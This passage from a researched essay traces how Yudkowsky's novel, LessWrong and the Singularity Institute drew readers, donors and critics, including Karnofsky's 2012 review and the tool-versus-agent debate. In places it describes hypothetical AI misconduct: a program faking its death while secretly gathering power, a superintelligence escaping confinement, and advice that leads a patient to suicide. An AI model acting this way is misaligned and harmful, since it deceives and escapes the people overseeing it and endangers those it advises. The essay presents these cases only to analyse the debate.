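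### Money and jobs between chapters

Readers often waited months for a chapter, and they were most eager for more when they read the notes that accompanied it. Yudkowsky used the notes to advertise fan art and friends' businesses, and to raise money and recruit staff for his institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which he helped launch in 2012.

| Date | Appeal | What Yudkowsky offered or urged |
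|---|---|---|
| Summer 2011 | Singularity Institute, donations matched up to $125,000 | A chapter every six days, rising to one every three days if donors completed the match |
| March 2012 | $1.6 million to launch what became CFAR | An update every two days until he ran out of chapters |
| December 2012 | CFAR, donations matched up to $60,000 | Full-time work on the novel until it was finished, if readers gave CFAR $1 million |
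| August 2013 | The institute, donations matched up to $200,000 | "act heroically!" |
| December 2013 | The institute, $250,000 in matching funds from Thiel; CFAR, up to $150,000 | To get involved in "the Plot" |

Yudkowsky wrote that he did not really expect anyone to pay the $1.6 million. He made the $1 million offer in HPMOR's note of December 2012, explaining that CFAR did not pay him and that the Singularity Institute, which did, had agreed to release him. That money does not seem to have arrived either, and in 2013 he was still writing during a few weeks of paid leave at a time.

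These offers were trades, in which donors would get chapters sooner. The followers Weber describes give out of devotion, without being promised anything. In his later appeals, Yudkowsky asked readers to help prevent a disaster, not to support him, though these appeals look more like requests for devotion. HPMOR's *Author's Note Ch. 97* (2013) said that only 280 people had given to the institute in 2012 and about 3,000 had ever given, and told readers not to assume someone else was taking care of it. With a day left, the drive had reached $150,063. Even if all 280 donors had come through the novel, and it had only 50,000 readers, fewer than one reader in 170 would have given that year.

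Some readers may also have donated because Yudkowsky had given them a very long book for free and they felt they should return the favour. Harry describes this tendency in chapter 7, where he recalls an experiment in which an unconditional gift of $5 got twice as many people to fill in a survey as the promise of $50 for doing so. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's offers of faster chapters in return for donations were the less effective way to ask.

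The recruiting notes were much more welcoming than the institute's forbidding old page for programmers. In 2012 Yudkowsky wanted teachers, curriculum developers, assistants and people to test exercises, and he told anyone who was unsure to apply. HPMOR's *Author's Note, Ch. 99-101* (2013) advertised for a director of operations and added that important things are done "by whoever actually shows up", not by those best suited to them. This appeal was almost the opposite of a charismatic call, in which the leader picks out the gifted.

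Some readers showed Yudkowsky more impatience than reverence. During a gap of several months, so many of them demanded the chapters he was holding back that he compared their picture of him to an "evil hoardy dragon". He asked them to stop because each message hurt a little, and other readers responded by sending him many kind words.

### Critics

The novel divided fan fiction readers from the start. The science fiction writer David Brin praised it, and the legal scholar William Baude called it the best Harry Potter book ever written. Amanda Silberling wrote in TechCrunch that it was entertaining but also "really tedious".

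The scientific criticism is more damaging, because the author set out to teach. The pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 gave the book 1.5 stars out of 5 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*. The reviewer liked some changes to Rowling's world, including the Interdict of Merlin, but considered the science lessons unreliable and objected that Harry solves problems by thinking hard instead of testing his ideas.

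The objection applies to Harry's greatest discovery, though not to the 2-4-6 scene, which shows that Hermione should have tested more. Wizards believe that they can transform only whole objects. Harry learns to transform part of one by thinking in terms of timeless physics, and this power later saves his life. Yudkowsky had presented timeless physics, a speculative theory in which time is not fundamental, in his essays on quantum mechanics. The disputed theory succeeds in the story only because Yudkowsky decided that it would. A reader who became more confident in the physics would have been responding to something like Weber's proof, a success that is no evidence for the claim.

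In 2013 critics accused Yudkowsky of sexism for having a troll kill Hermione, which left Harry to grieve and act. Comics readers call killing a woman to give a man a motive "fridging". Yudkowsky wrote a long reply, although he thought that a text had failed if its author had to explain it. He called his remarks about the story only "the Opinion of God", because fans often call such remarks by an author the "Word of God", and he advised most people not to read them. At the end of the story Hermione comes back to life and is almost impossible to kill, and Harry expects her to destroy the remaining Dementors.

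### Bringing people in

Yudkowsky drafted the book on rationality that he had once hoped would attract recruits, but test readers found it unexciting. He suspected that his energy had gone into the first 63 chapters of the novel, which he was writing in his spare time. The novel attracted recruits instead. The reviewer in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, published in January 2014, regularly asked people who had just made a first donation or done some useful research how they had become involved. The most common first contact was now the novel, followed by the Sequences. The institute had kept Yudkowsky on salary while he wrote, and in 2013 it gave schools, universities and companies more than 2,500 paperbacks of the first 17 chapters. The reviewer guessed that these brought 100 to 400 people a month to the novel's website.

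According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people who were interested in future technology but often reasoned badly about it. The essays and the novel attracted people who wanted to reason better, and these readers were more likely to do something useful when someone later explained the danger of AI. The economist James Miller, a donor to the institute, called the novel an "excellent marketing strategy" in 2012. Miller agreed with Yudkowsky, but called it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that other people would too once they became more rational. Duncan later described the book as a "recruiting pipeline". Its readers still had to find the argument about AI convincing, and most never gave the institute anything.

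Later surveys cover effective altruists and people working for the long-term future, many of them concerned with AI. In a 2019 survey, 2,137 effective altruists said where they had first heard of the movement, and about 205 of them named LessWrong. Of those 205 or so, 58 gave further details. About 14 of the 58 mentioned the novel, which came up more often than anything else.

Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people in the autumn of 2020, most of them chosen because their careers seemed especially valuable. It counted the novel as a separate influence even when a friend had recommended it, reasoning that someone else could have done so instead. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reported that Yudkowsky's writings were among the seven influences that had helped respondents most consistently, along with Bostrom's and Peter Singer's. This result covers his essays as well as his fiction. The survey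 also missed anyone the novel had put off altogether, and even among respondents, rationalist writings and organisations drew more negative reactions than others did. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of the most prominent AI safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including the novel, with helping them decide to join the field.

Other people used the book as popular science. In 2018 the Swedish sceptics' society (VoF) published the first ten chapters as *Harry Potter och den vetenskapliga metoden* ("Harry Potter and the Scientific Method"), with a list of further reading. In Russia that year, 7,278 people paid a total of about $175,000 for a printed edition. The organiser had planned 1,000 copies but printed about 21,000, and he sent some to schools as prizes for olympiad winners.

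In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies of the novel to winners of two mathematical olympiads. A critic objected that nobody had shown this was among the best uses of the money, whether the goal was to recruit the winners or to teach them to reason. A defender of the grant replied that recruiting them should not be the goal.

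## Other LessWrong writers and GiveWell's 2012 review

Yudkowsky's novel and essays brought many readers to LessWrong, but readers there often scored other writers' posts higher. On the site's list of posts from 2012, two essays by Scott Alexander lead with 610 and 425 points. A long argument against giving money to the Singularity Institute is third, with 330, and Yudkowsky's best-scoring post of the year is ninth, with 194. Readers cast some of these votes years later, so the order in 2012 was slightly different. Popularity also differs from authority, since readers can enjoy several writers and still defer to one. Testing Yudkowsky's authority requires looking at what happened when other writers contradicted him.

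### Votes as a form of review

Karma worked a little like anonymous peer review, except that readers judged a post after it was published and did not have to give reasons. A post could score highly because it was right, or only because it was funny or repeated what readers already believed.

Alexander, who was training as a doctor, took ideas from economics and psychology and explained them in plain language. In his 610-point essay, he argues that it can be wise to defend an arbitrary line on a slippery slope, because someone who gives up a little at a time may end up somewhere he would never have agreed to go. In the summer of 2012 he also wrote a series of posts introducing game theory. His medical training did not qualify him in game theory, so readers had to judge the explanations for themselves. His surveys gave them another reason to trust him, because he published results that embarrassed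 the community, such as its poor calibration.

Gwern wrote long studies on subjects like spaced repetition, a way of timing revision to forget less, and gave references for most of the claims in them. In a typical study, an analysis of cryonics sign-ups, Gwern explains which survey responses were left out and how many answers were missing. Readers knew nothing about the person behind the pseudonym, but they could look up the references or redo the calculations. Muehlhauser became known for literature reviews. Two of his popular posts from 2012 summarise psychological research on procrastination and on reinforcement, the use of rewards to change behaviour.

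According to a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the critical post from May 2012, the institute had run a points system for its visiting fellows that rewarded conference papers and karma, so strangers' votes could improve a fellow's standing there. The system gave no points for administrative work, apart from cleaning the house and driving people around.

Votes could also hide a writer's comments, because most readers had set the site to hide any that scored below −3. In April 2012 Richard Loosemore, who was working on his own AI design, complained on Facebook that LessWrong had thrown out all his contributions within a day of Yudkowsky taking an interest in them. He had argued that Yudkowsky misunderstood the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that a being physically identical to a person but without consciousness is at least conceivable. Muehlhauser answered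 that nobody had removed anything; readers had voted Loosemore's comments down, and the site had hidden the worst-rated ones.

Chalmers then joined the discussion and, according to Loosemore, also explained that Yudkowsky had misunderstood him. Nobody hid Chalmers's comments. Readers may have been more willing to listen to a famous philosopher than to an irritating stranger, or Chalmers may have been more polite and argued better. Either way, they let him contradict Yudkowsky on a question where Yudkowsky had taken a firm public position.

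Yudkowsky had no more say over the votes than other members, but he helped decide which posts to promote to the site's main feed. One critic called this soft censorship, citing a post on politics that was not promoted despite a good score and nearly 800 responses. Another member reported that readers had voted up his comments criticising Bayesianism, cryonics and the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. The editors seem to have been warier of politics than of criticism of Yudkowsky's ideas.

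### From blogger to director

Muehlhauser wrote a blog about atheism before he came to LessWrong. One longtime reader remembered an early exchange in which he earnestly offered Yudkowsky help and Yudkowsky was "confidently dismissive". The reader felt sorry for him and was surprised that he persisted. If the reader's memory is right, Yudkowsky did not call Muehlhauser in Weber's sense, since he saw no gift in him at first and Muehlhauser got noticed through other people's votes.

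Muehlhauser had never managed anything when he became executive director in November 2011, and he was reluctant to take the job. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said he had solved almost every problem so far by reading what experts said about it, consulting sympathetic people who had solved it before, and doing what they told him. When he called the institute's official advisers, most of them were pleased, because nobody at the institute had ever asked them for advice. Someone recommended *The Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and another commenter thought every young charity he knew had needed such a book.

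Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. He had hoped others could run it while he wrote the Sequences and worked on Friendly AI, but they had not succeeded either. One commenter said this was the only established organisation they could think of that would hand control to "an untrained intern" with no outside status. The appointment doesn't rule out charisma, since a charismatic leader can delegate, but Yudkowsky was publicly admitting that he lacked a talent his movement needed.

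Yudkowsky did not always get his way on the institute's board either. The institute had once funded AI research by Ben Goertzel, which Yudkowsky considered hopeless. He recalled that Tyler Emerson, then the director, had argued for the project on political grounds. Yudkowsky evidently thought he could have vetoed it, but he saw no danger in it, so he "just sighed" and did not use his political capital to stop it.

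### How original were the Sequences?

In January 2011, before he joined the institute, Muehlhauser wrote a post on what he called the neglected virtue of scholarship. Yudkowsky had listed scholarship among the virtues of a rationalist, and Muehlhauser thought LessWrong users did not practise it enough. He argued that people who tried to work everything out for themselves would waste years on questions that specialists had already answered, or at least narrowed down.

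Muehlhauser applied this to the Sequences in September 2012. *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* argues that the essays agree closely with earlier academic work, and that readers could not see the agreement because Yudkowsky cited few sources and preferred to work out much of philosophy on his own. Muehlhauser expected some readers to overestimate the essays' originality, others to think LessWrong's opinions more eccentric than they were, and those who wanted to learn more to have trouble finding the relevant research. He then listed academic precedents.

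Yudkowsky was displeased with the post and didn't see what good it was meant to do. He pointed out that several of the works on the list had appeared after his essays, so one might as well say that academics were agreeing with him. He granted that many of his essays were better explanations of existing ideas about evolution, probability and cognitive bias, but said that he had quoted or cited those ideas where appropriate. He said people who introduced LessWrong to others should refer to the original researchers and not talk as though he had discovered these ideas. He thought that nothing in academic language made the same point as some of his other writing.

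Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both accepted that much of the material was old, and they differed over how much of the rest was new. One reader was surprised that Muehlhauser had not cleared the post with Yudkowsky, since he ran Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser corrected one entry after a commenter showed that it concerned a different kind of cooperation between programs than Yudkowsky had discussed. He also admitted that he had not searched hard and had listed only precedents he already knew. Despite Yudkowsky's displeasure, the post now has 244 points, the sixth-highest score of 2012.

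One commenter welcomed it for a practical reason. When he told newcomers at his local meetup that the group took most of its ideas from one website, he suspected that half of them thought the group was "some wacko internet cult". References to professors would have reassured them.

Muehlhauser had treated the argument about AI the same way. His 2012 timeline of earlier ideas about AI risk begins in the nineteenth century and stops in 1993, three years before Yudkowsky wrote his first essay on the singularity.

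| Year | Writer | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler | Machines may outgrow people and replace them |
| 1947 | Jack Williamson | Robots told to guard people from harm interfere with every part of their lives |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | Machines may design better machines, so their goals must suit people |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | Switching off the power may fail, so the machine's motives matter most |
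| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan | A program fakes its own death while it secretly gathers power |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | A superintelligence would find a way out of physical confinement |

Yudkowsky tried to prove the same point as Vinge with his role-play wagers in 2002. His argument about human values is close to one in a 1974 paper by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi, who wrote that people could make a robot perfectly safe only if they knew all their own purposes and needs, including those that might arise in future.

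A reader wondered whether this history was worth Muehlhauser's time. He answered that his research assistants had done most of the work, and that knowing how many people had contributed could "reduce unwarranted hero worship". He wrote that the ideas had not appeared all at once in the minds of a few great men. Many of the ideas come from novels, though, and imagining a deceptive computer doesn't show that a real one would deceive. The timeline shows that Yudkowsky inherited most of the pieces of his argument, but not that anyone had put them together before him or had tried as persistently to turn them into a research problem.

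Of the community's writers, Muehlhauser comes closest to Weber's teacher, who passes on knowledge acquired from others. When a commenter called him a textbook writer at heart, he cheerfully agreed. He wrote that most of his papers barely counted as original research, and that new insights into Friendly AI would probably have to come from somebody else. But, like Yudkowsky, he had neither the guru's commission to teach nor a claim on his readers' obedience. His readers could also follow his references and stop relying on him, which a guru's pupil could not do with his master.

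The argument over whether other people had written the same things before the Sequences was mostly about giving credit and finding further reading, which is how people argue about a textbook. If readers had thought of the Sequences as revelation, earlier versions would have mattered a great deal, because a prophet's authority depends on where he got his message.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar and was then best known for recommending work against disease in poor countries. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors, but that he planned to learn more and attend its annual conference. GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute, and in May 2012 he answered them in full. He posted the answer only on LessWrong because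 he thought everyone who would care about it read the site.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky writes that the institute's argument had always seemed to him to skip important steps. He had long deferred to other people because he assumed that he did not understand the subject well enough, and some of the institute's supporters had told him so. After many conversations with supporters and well-informed sceptics, he decided that his objections were more than "layman's misunderstandings". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was among those who commented on his draft, though Karnofsky noted that his reviewers did not necessarily agree with him.

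He began by setting out the institute's argument as he understood it:

1. Within the next 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
2. The machine will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act to get the highest score.
3. It will be so powerful that people cannot stop it from reshaping the world to suit that function.
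4. The function must therefore fit reasonably well with what people want, or the machine will in effect wipe them out.
5. It will not fit unless someone takes great care, because the things people value are a tiny part of what is possible.
6. It is therefore crucial to develop a theory of how to make such a function "Friendly" before anyone builds the machine.

Karnofsky doubted that the theory would work even if the institute completed it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on a machine with a formal proof of safety, even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the proof. The proof might contain a mistake or use a wrong definition of safety, or the machine might have a false picture of the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member who knew cryptography, a field where researchers have often proved a system secure and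 later found errors in the proof or its definition of security. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error would be enough to cause disaster. The plan allowed no trial run, and Karnofsky's general rule was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

Karnofsky also rejected the assumption that the machine would act on its own to maximise a score. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. He thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they could build a very intelligent machine that only displayed its conclusions. Such a machine could help them work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's current research obsolete. He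 argued that the institute might be increasing the danger by assuming that the machine would be an agent.

His last main objection was that the argument depended on a sudden leap from existing software to a machine that surpassed people at everything. If narrower programs improved gradually, they might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Programmers might also find that making a program intelligent and making it helpful were the same task. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

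If both of Karnofsky's estimates were right, the theory had less than a one in ten chance of mattering, and a machine built on it had less than a one in ten chance of turning out well. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than one in a hundred. Supporters had told him that even a tiny chance was worth funding when humanity's survival was at stake. He considered this reasoning invalid, and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too.

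### Endorsements and superior rationality

The rest of the review is about the people. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate LessWrong thread, reprints this part, including his complaint that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. He thought that if the institute's claims were as important as it said and it argued them well, more impressive people should have agreed with it by then. Supporters mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had found no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views, and their speeches at its conferences suggested that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. They might have supported the institute only because they liked its conference.

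Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute, had given Karnofsky a better example the year before, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" This is much closer to what Karnofsky wanted because Looks knew the field, though it doesn't show which of Yudkowsky's claims Looks accepted.

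Some readers thought Karnofsky was asking for the wrong thing. One wrote that if donors could rely on prestige, they would already be giving to the best charities and nobody would need GiveWell. Another replied that endorsements differ in value, since a leading epidemiologist's support for a malaria charity is evidence that its methods work, while a film star's photograph with some children is not. By that standard, Thiel's money was weak evidence. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) made the same point by citing an energy company that had raised nearly $100 million despite physics the critic considered absurd.

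Karnofsky was harshest about the belief that the institute's staff and supporters were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he did not think they showed that their author was rational, any more than pleasant essays about basketball would show that their author could play. He came close to describing charismatic recognition when he said he suspected that admirers credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed clever, without asking how much in them was new or useful.

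Karnofsky would have been persuaded by success, such as a profitable company, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or the accumulation of wealth and power. Success is ordinary evidence for this particular claim, even though the standard sounds like Weber's proof, because people who claim to be good at reaching their goals ought to reach some. Karnofsky took the standard from Yudkowsky, who had warned readers against calling anyone rational except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Critics could apply this rule to Yudkowsky himself, as they could his warnings about cults.

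Karnofsky thought the belief was harmful because it let the institute blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning rather than its own weak arguments, and because it made the institute too selective about whom it hired and listened to. He also listed more ordinary failings. The institute published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

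### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's review and told him that his complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky printed this at the top of the review and counted it in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser's full answer, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, concedes that the arguments were often vague. It quotes another LessWrong writer, Chris Hallquist, who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson but could not tell what several of the points were.

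Muehlhauser also agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought its staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated their own rationality, as he had himself. He wrote that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about developing the organisation. He rejected success as the test of rationality, because psychologists use the word for the quality of someone's thinking, and good thinking can still fail for lack of money or luck. He defended the blog posts and the novel as a way to find donors and talented recruits, without whom there could be no research team. He thought the chance of a catastrophe from AI was substantial, so he denied that the case rested on a tiny probability.

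Yudkowsky left the organisational complaints to Muehlhauser and answered the point about tools. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he argued that the word "tool" only sounded safe. A machine that shows people plans must predict how they will react, and its programmers must define what counts as a good explanation. In one example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Requiring accurate answers would not prevent this, because the patient's despair makes the prediction come true.

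People often couldn't check the machine's advice anyway. If it displayed a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer, they would have to trust it. Yudkowsky added that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and share-trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. A system administrator said in the comments that at work he would write a program to answer a question, then let it act by itself once it had been reliable for a while.

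Yudkowsky's main conclusion was that the world needed specialists in Friendly AI, whichever kind of machine people built, because only specialists could compare the risks. He wrote that this "isn't meant as an argument from authority" and invited anyone to bring him a precise design so that he could show a neutral judge how its mathematics would go wrong. The offer relied on the judge rather than his own standing. But hardly anyone outside his circle claimed the expertise he described, so in practice he was asking donors to trust that circle's judgement until more specialists existed.

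Karnofsky thanked them both but changed his mind about very little. He still thought the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development. He also thought the two men had made his task harder by describing the institute's mission more broadly. A group that promises to solve one mathematical problem can show its results, but if it promises to reduce AI risk in general, donors have to trust its people and so should demand more impressive people.

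### The vote on the review

The LessWrong Wiki article *Holden Karnofsky* records that the review became the most upvoted article in the site's history. Muehlhauser noted at the time that it had more upvotes than anything he or Yudkowsky had written. He said he would now laugh harder than ever at people who called LessWrong an "Eliezer-cult that suppresses dissent".

The vote is good evidence against that charge, but weaker than he thought. Readers could see at the top of the post that the institute's director largely agreed with it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had voted for it the moment he saw it, and he thanked Karnofsky warmly, so readers could praise the post without defying Yudkowsky. One commenter noticed this problem and suggested that a true test would be a post that Yudkowsky dismissed until others persuaded him to take it seriously.

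Yudkowsky called the review only the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after Hanson's. Several members told him in the comments that this was wrong. One found it "a bit exasperating" and asked whether he had read his comments. Another named earlier critics and objected to defining "informed" so narrowly that almost nobody qualified. A third said that most of Karnofsky's points had circulated on the site for years, and doubted the review had persuaded anyone. Others answered that it had persuaded them, including one who had often heard on LessWrong that giving to the institute was a good idea but had never seen the case against it set out.

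The same thread also shows that some people were afraid to correct him. Yudkowsky claimed, partly in capital letters, that he had not deleted Roko's post, and Wei Dai corrected him by quoting the comment in which Yudkowsky had banned it. Yudkowsky withdrew the claim and said he had little trust in his own memory. Another reader had remembered the comment too, but "chickened out" of mentioning it because the capitals suggested that Yudkowsky would not take the correction kindly. This surprised a member who thought the evidence was beyond dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that his brain did not want to accept that his status now let him hit people much harder than he could at twelve.

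One reader kept quiet about a plain factual error of Yudkowsky's because he was afraid of a rebuke, as people do with irritable professors. This went beyond ordinary respect, but he did not seem to think that Yudkowsky must be right or that he owed him silence. Someone else corrected the error in public, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another member had turned down an unpaid association with the institute because he thought it would make him feel less free to criticise or defend it. His worry was about belonging to an organisation and would have applied to any employer with a public position.

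Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words in reply if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board endorsed them. A statement from Yudkowsky alone would not have counted. In Weber's terms, Karnofsky was treating the institute as a legal authority, in which the right to speak for it comes from holding an office rather than from being the founder.

### What the institute changed

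Some reforms had begun before the review. By May 2012 the institute had combined its bank accounts, and three or four people were checking them regularly. It also had a strategic plan and had begun publishing monthly updates. Muehlhauser listed these improvements with some pride, which made a few readers uncomfortable, since most charities would take them for granted. He replied that he was embarrassed by the past and that the institute had been in bad shape for more than a decade. A volunteer for Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, thought this was normal because, in his experience, groups of enthusiasts commonly took years to become professional organisations, and everyone involved felt stupid afterwards.

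The institute also published more for academic readers. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), a chapter in a scholarly collection on the singularity, drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky had made that argument on his blog, but readers of the chapter could check it against other people's research. The rationality training moved to CFAR in 2012, and the institute took its new name in January 2013.

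MIRI also began inviting mathematicians to workshops. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that Paul Christiano was still developing a result from the November 2012 workshop, a theory that lets a formal system assign probabilities to statements about itself. Muehlhauser and two colleagues ran the administration and the workshops. Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible so that other people could work on them. Ten years earlier, he had planned to choose a small team of exceptional programmers to build the AI with him.

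These changes did not satisfy everyone. The critic in *Tumblr on MIRI*, who had a physics doctorate and worked in machine learning, found the institute's papers on Löb's theorem interesting. The theorem concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, which matters for a machine that has to trust a redesigned version of itself. But the critic noticed that none of the results had been peer reviewed. By 2014 outsiders could at least examine the mathematics, which an abusive critic on LessWrong had once demanded to see.

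Karnofsky later took the risks from advanced AI far more seriously than he had in 2012. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, he stepped down as head of Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to work on what those risks mean for international security.

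## Books by established authors: Kurzweil in 2005 and Bostrom in 2014

In 2012 Karnofsky complained that hardly anyone impressive endorsed the Singularity Institute's specific views. By the end of 2015 Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman had all praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which presented most of those views. In Weber's account, people feel bound by a charismatic leader's message because of who announces it. Such a message should therefore lose much of its force when someone else delivers it, while a good argument should lose none. *Superintelligence* and Kurzweil's earlier book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) allow a rough test of this, because Bostrom and Kurzweil had reputations that did not depend on Yudkowsky.

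### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil was 57 and a famous inventor when his 652-page book came out. He argued that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, but another takes over, as transistors did when vacuum tubes stopped getting faster. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing as a person does, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 sequel.

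Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. A process that will eventually level off looks exponential at first. Modis argued that if technology follows this pattern, it would improve only about a hundredfold after the point where Kurzweil expected it to explode. The neuroscientist David Linden thought Kurzweil had confused data about the brain, which scientists were collecting ever faster, with understanding of it, which grew much more slowly.

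Kurzweil's involvement helped make the Singularity Institute better known. He helped organise its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, and sat on its board from 2007 to 2010. At the end of 2012, shortly before changing its name, the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had co-founded.

But Kurzweil did not share the institute's main worry. He listed out-of-control AI among the dangers of new technology, but thought the best protection was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, since machines that grew up within society would reflect its values. He also expected people to merge with machines as implants gradually took over the work of the brain, so there would be no separate species of machine to fear. Yudkowsky's seed AI is separate from people from the start and has whatever goals its programmers managed to give it, which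 a tolerant society would not change. The two sides also disagreed about dates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* declines to forecast when such an AI will arrive, although the institute's early papers had given dates.

In some ways Kurzweil sounded more like a prophet than Yudkowsky did. He divided history into six epochs, ending with one in which the universe wakes up, and wrote that evolution moves toward the qualities people attribute to God. But he asked less of his readers. Yudkowsky had reserved "singularitarian" for people who worked to bring the singularity about, while Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understood the idea and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

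Kurzweil's standing won the book prominent reviews, but many were sceptical. In the New York Times, Janet Maslin admired its bravado but found much of the thinking "pie in the sky". In Nature, the physicist Paul Davies enjoyed it but advised readers to take it with a huge dose of salt.

### An Oxford volume and an interview

Yudkowsky had begun to receive some academic recognition of his own. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told eight mailing lists that he had drafted two chapters for a volume Bostrom was editing, and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. One chapter explained how cognitive biases distort people's judgement of global risks. He called the other "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and wanted people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's book-length paper of 2001, to link to the new chapter instead.

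Oxford University Press published both chapters in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* runs to 38 pages, and Russell and Norvig cited it in their textbook a year later. Bostrom had known Yudkowsky since the Extropians list, so the invitation was not an independent judgement. But the chapter gave academics a text by Yudkowsky that they could cite without embarrassment.

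In 2011 John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, interviewed Yudkowsky for his own widely read website. Baez had been a fan of Yudkowsky's work for some time, but not an uncritical one. He expected many readers to recoil from the idea that a self-improving AI was the best way to protect humanity. He also wished that singularitarians would talk more with people who feared other disasters, because like-minded groups become more confident than outsiders think reasonable.

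Yudkowsky told Baez that he wanted to spend at least a year studying mathematics, out of "a sense of inadequacy". He knew practically no advanced mathematics by a real mathematician's standard, and was embarrassed when people complimented his ability. Herreshoff, his sometime colleague, once took 30 seconds to prove a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky did credit himself with good taste in results, because when he told Herreshoff that an answer looked wrong, it was wrong perhaps half the time.

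Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite itself should keep the goals it started with, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone to die. But Yudkowsky said he could not turn this argument into a formal proof, because existing theories of rational choice fail when an agent alters the part of itself that makes the alterations. A mathematician could see from this exactly which part of the case he had not proved. Baez's interest in him was therefore ordinary intellectual respect and did not commit Baez to his conclusions.

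### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The title page of *Superintelligence* lists Bostrom as a professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. In the book, Bostrom (2014) distanced himself from the way earlier writers had discussed the subject. He credited Vinge and Kurzweil with popularising the idea of a singularity, but avoided the word because it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura, and said that his case did not depend on extrapolating growth curves. He may have decided to avoid the word fairly late, because OUP Canada lists the fourth chapter as "Singularity Dynamics", while the printed book calls it "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion".

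Bostrom also avoided predicting when superintelligence would arrive, saying only that it was somewhat likely to happen this century. He warned in his preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", although he thought the alternatives in the literature were worse. Yudkowsky could be just as modest about his own abilities, but he usually stated his conclusions more bluntly.

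Goertzel (2015) makes the most direct comparison of Yudkowsky and Bostrom in *Superintelligence*, a long review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. Goertzel disagreed with both writers about how likely a catastrophe was. He found that Yudkowsky had already expressed every big idea in the book, though more informally and often in a more extreme form. In his view, Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to "an exclusive club of super-brights", while Bostrom wrote for the "buttoned-down grown-up world". He compared Bostrom to Chalmers, who in 2010 had analyzed Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a singularity with philosophical rigor.

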